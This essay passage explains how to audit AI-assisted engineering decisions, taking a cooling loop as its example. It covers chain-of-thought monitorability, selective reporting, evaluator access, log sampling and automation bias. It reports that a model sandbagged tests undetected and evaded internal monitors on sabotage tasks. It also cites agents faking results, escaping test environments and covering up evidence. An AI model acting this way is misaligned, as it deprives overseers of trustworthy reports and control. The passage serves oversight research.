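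Written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, according to two 2025 studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. A model may pick 55 rather than 50 percent without writing any steps, but it probably can't work out a sequence for three valves and two pumps without them. The written reasoning is therefore better evidence for difficult proposals than for easy ones. Even for difficult proposals it needs care, because the same paper cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

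Reasoning can also be accurate but incomplete. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can use the reasoning to see what the model is doing. A model can appear faithful but be hard to monitor because it omits key factors. In the cooling loop, the rising temperature may have influenced the proposal, while the unmentioned leftover line influenced it more.

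OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

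These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and it considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But fewer flags could also mean that a monitor missed more, and the overview doesn't explain how OpenAI distinguished this from better behaviour. Nothing here suggests that a model proposing valve settings would hide its motives. As OpenAI concludes, auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

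In an engineering audit, the most direct way to test a suspected cause is to remove it. The auditor can send the saved request 100 times unchanged and 100 times without the leftover line. If the share of replies proposing 55 percent drops from 81 to 30 percent, then regardless of the reasoning the model gave, the line affected its proposals.

### Runs that nobody reports

Selective reporting can make a poor proposal look good even if every log is genuine. A valve setting that passes one run in five has an 89 percent chance of passing at least once in ten runs, because 1 − 0.8¹⁰ is 0.89.

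Registering each run with a witness beforehand exposes any that are later left out. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found some evidence that prior registration matters in medicine, using large US trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration began, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other research practices changed over the same period, so registration may explain only part of the difference.

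Registering a scenario before its official run gives less protection when the simulator is repeatable. The operator can try 50 scenarios on an unregistered computer, find one that passes, and then register it and run it officially, already knowing the result.

To prevent this, the witness can help choose the conditions. The operator first registers the manifest, including the range of conditions to test and the rule for drawing from it. The witness then sends a random number, which the harness uses to select the heat load, the starting temperature and the noise seed. Because the scenario is chosen after registration, the operator can't have rehearsed it. A registered run without a result must also count as a failure, or the operator could abandon runs that start badly.

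### Hashes of methods that stay secret

A company can publish hashes while withholding everything that would explain them. *A Frozen 12B Beats Frontier Models on Verified Work* (Schelpe, 2026) describes a commercial system that stores checked solution methods next to a language model. When a similar problem arrives, the system runs the stored method on the new numbers, and the language model generates no text. The system answered all 180 test problems correctly.

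Schelpe published the SHA-256 hashes of 41 result files, but the report "intentionally omits methodology, architecture, and configuration". Readers can get the files only under a non-disclosure agreement. Anyone who receives a file can use its hash to confirm that it hasn't changed since publication. The hashes can't show whether the test was fair or whether Schelpe left out less favourable files. A public test site lets anyone send queries and see the answers repeat, which is evidence of the system's behaviour, but the company's own software supplies the token counts shown there.

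Determinism alone does not make a system auditable, though the report also claims that its system is "Deterministic, hence auditable". A stored method with a mistake would return the same wrong answer every time, and an auditor without the method would have trouble finding out why. Schelpe's own definition of "verified" is more careful. It means that the item passed independent checks and reproduces exactly, which is not a proof that every answer is correct.

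The tests also have small samples. The 180 problems come from nine families, each with one stored method, so the sample for estimating how often a faulty method gets past the checks is closer to nine than to 180. Nine successes leave a failure rate of up to 28 percent plausible. Repeating the test with four language models adds little, because none of them generates anything at that stage. In a separate test of factual claims, the system rejected all three fabricated ones, but with so few cases, up to 63 percent of such claims could still get through.

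One control shows convincingly that the system depends on its stored methods, because it solved nothing when the store was emptied. But an outsider has to rely on the company's account of this result too.

### Who may see the record

A company can have legitimate reasons to keep safety information secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company gives outside evaluators access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. This goes further than publishing hashes, because someone independent has read the material.

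The value of such a review depends on its terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. Evaluators at the lowest of three planned access levels need Anthropic's approval to publish.

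On 14 October 2026, the day before this announcement, METR proposed that all developers let evaluators interview staff in private, allow timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Being open about redactions and limits takes an operator very little effort and makes an audit report much easier to interpret. If the auditors of the cooling loop did not see the plant description, their report is more useful when they state this than when they leave it out.

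OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

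Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. That criticism seems fair on the terms quoted. When the evidence for a conclusion is missing, readers have to trust the assessor, though they can see where they are doing so.

### More records than anyone can read

An auditor with full access may still not have time to read all the records. If the cooling loop writes eight log entries every five minutes, it produces about 840,000 a year. *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, an article in Global Security Mag, quotes several vendors. One of them, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His firm works in this market and he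 offers no data, but the volume of log entries supports his argument.

After agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR called on AI companies to investigate the worst incidents in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by major developers' agents, such as faking results, escaping from a test environment or working against what the user wanted. Even one investigation can involve a lot of reading. If the agents in an incident had exchanged 70,000 messages, one person spending a minute on each would need about 29 working weeks to read them, and a team of six would need almost five. Reading the messages may not be enough to explain them. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, as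 well as read the records.

Sampling gives an auditor less to read but can miss rare events. Suppose an auditor picks 300 of the cooling loop's roughly 105,000 yearly decisions at random and finds no violations. The violation rate is then probably below 1 percent, but there could still be about 1,000 bad decisions. If there was only one, the sample had a 0.3 percent chance of including it. The auditor should therefore use a program to check every decision against the rules it can apply, such as the 20-point limit, and keep the random sample for questions that need judgement.

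An operator could also have a language model read the logs and flag anything suspicious, but the model needs testing too. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Earlier that month, METR had argued that developers should protect the tools that record and display agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

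Frequent reviews would keep the backlog smaller. In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessment of AI developers, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Monthly reviews of the cooling loop would each cover about 9,000 decisions, and the engineers would still remember why they changed a rule.

### Approvals that add little

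An operator who must approve proposals faces the same volume in real time. A log entry with a name, a time and the contents of the screen proves that someone pressed "approve", but not that they would have noticed a bad proposal.

People tend to accept a machine's suggestions even when other information contradicts them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category in 82 percent of cases when the suggestion was correct, but in only 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. These percentages don't transfer to the cooling loop, because a scan is harder to judge than a valve position, but they do show that expertise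 only partly protects against the bias.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which also affects experts and teams.

An operator could require reviewers to enter their own valve setting before they see the model's. The log would then contain an independent judgement to compare with the proposal, though each decision would take longer. This is practical for a single setpoint, but hardly for a part with hundreds of dimensions.

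Auditors can also measure how well approval works. In simulation, the harness can occasionally replace the model's proposal with a bad one, such as closing the valve while the coolant is heating up, and log whether the reviewer refuses it. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted proposals, an auditor can estimate that approval stops roughly 60 percent of errors of that kind, with a wide margin of error because the sample is small. The harness has to label the planted proposals in a part of the log that reviewers can't see, so that nobody later mistakes them for the model's own.
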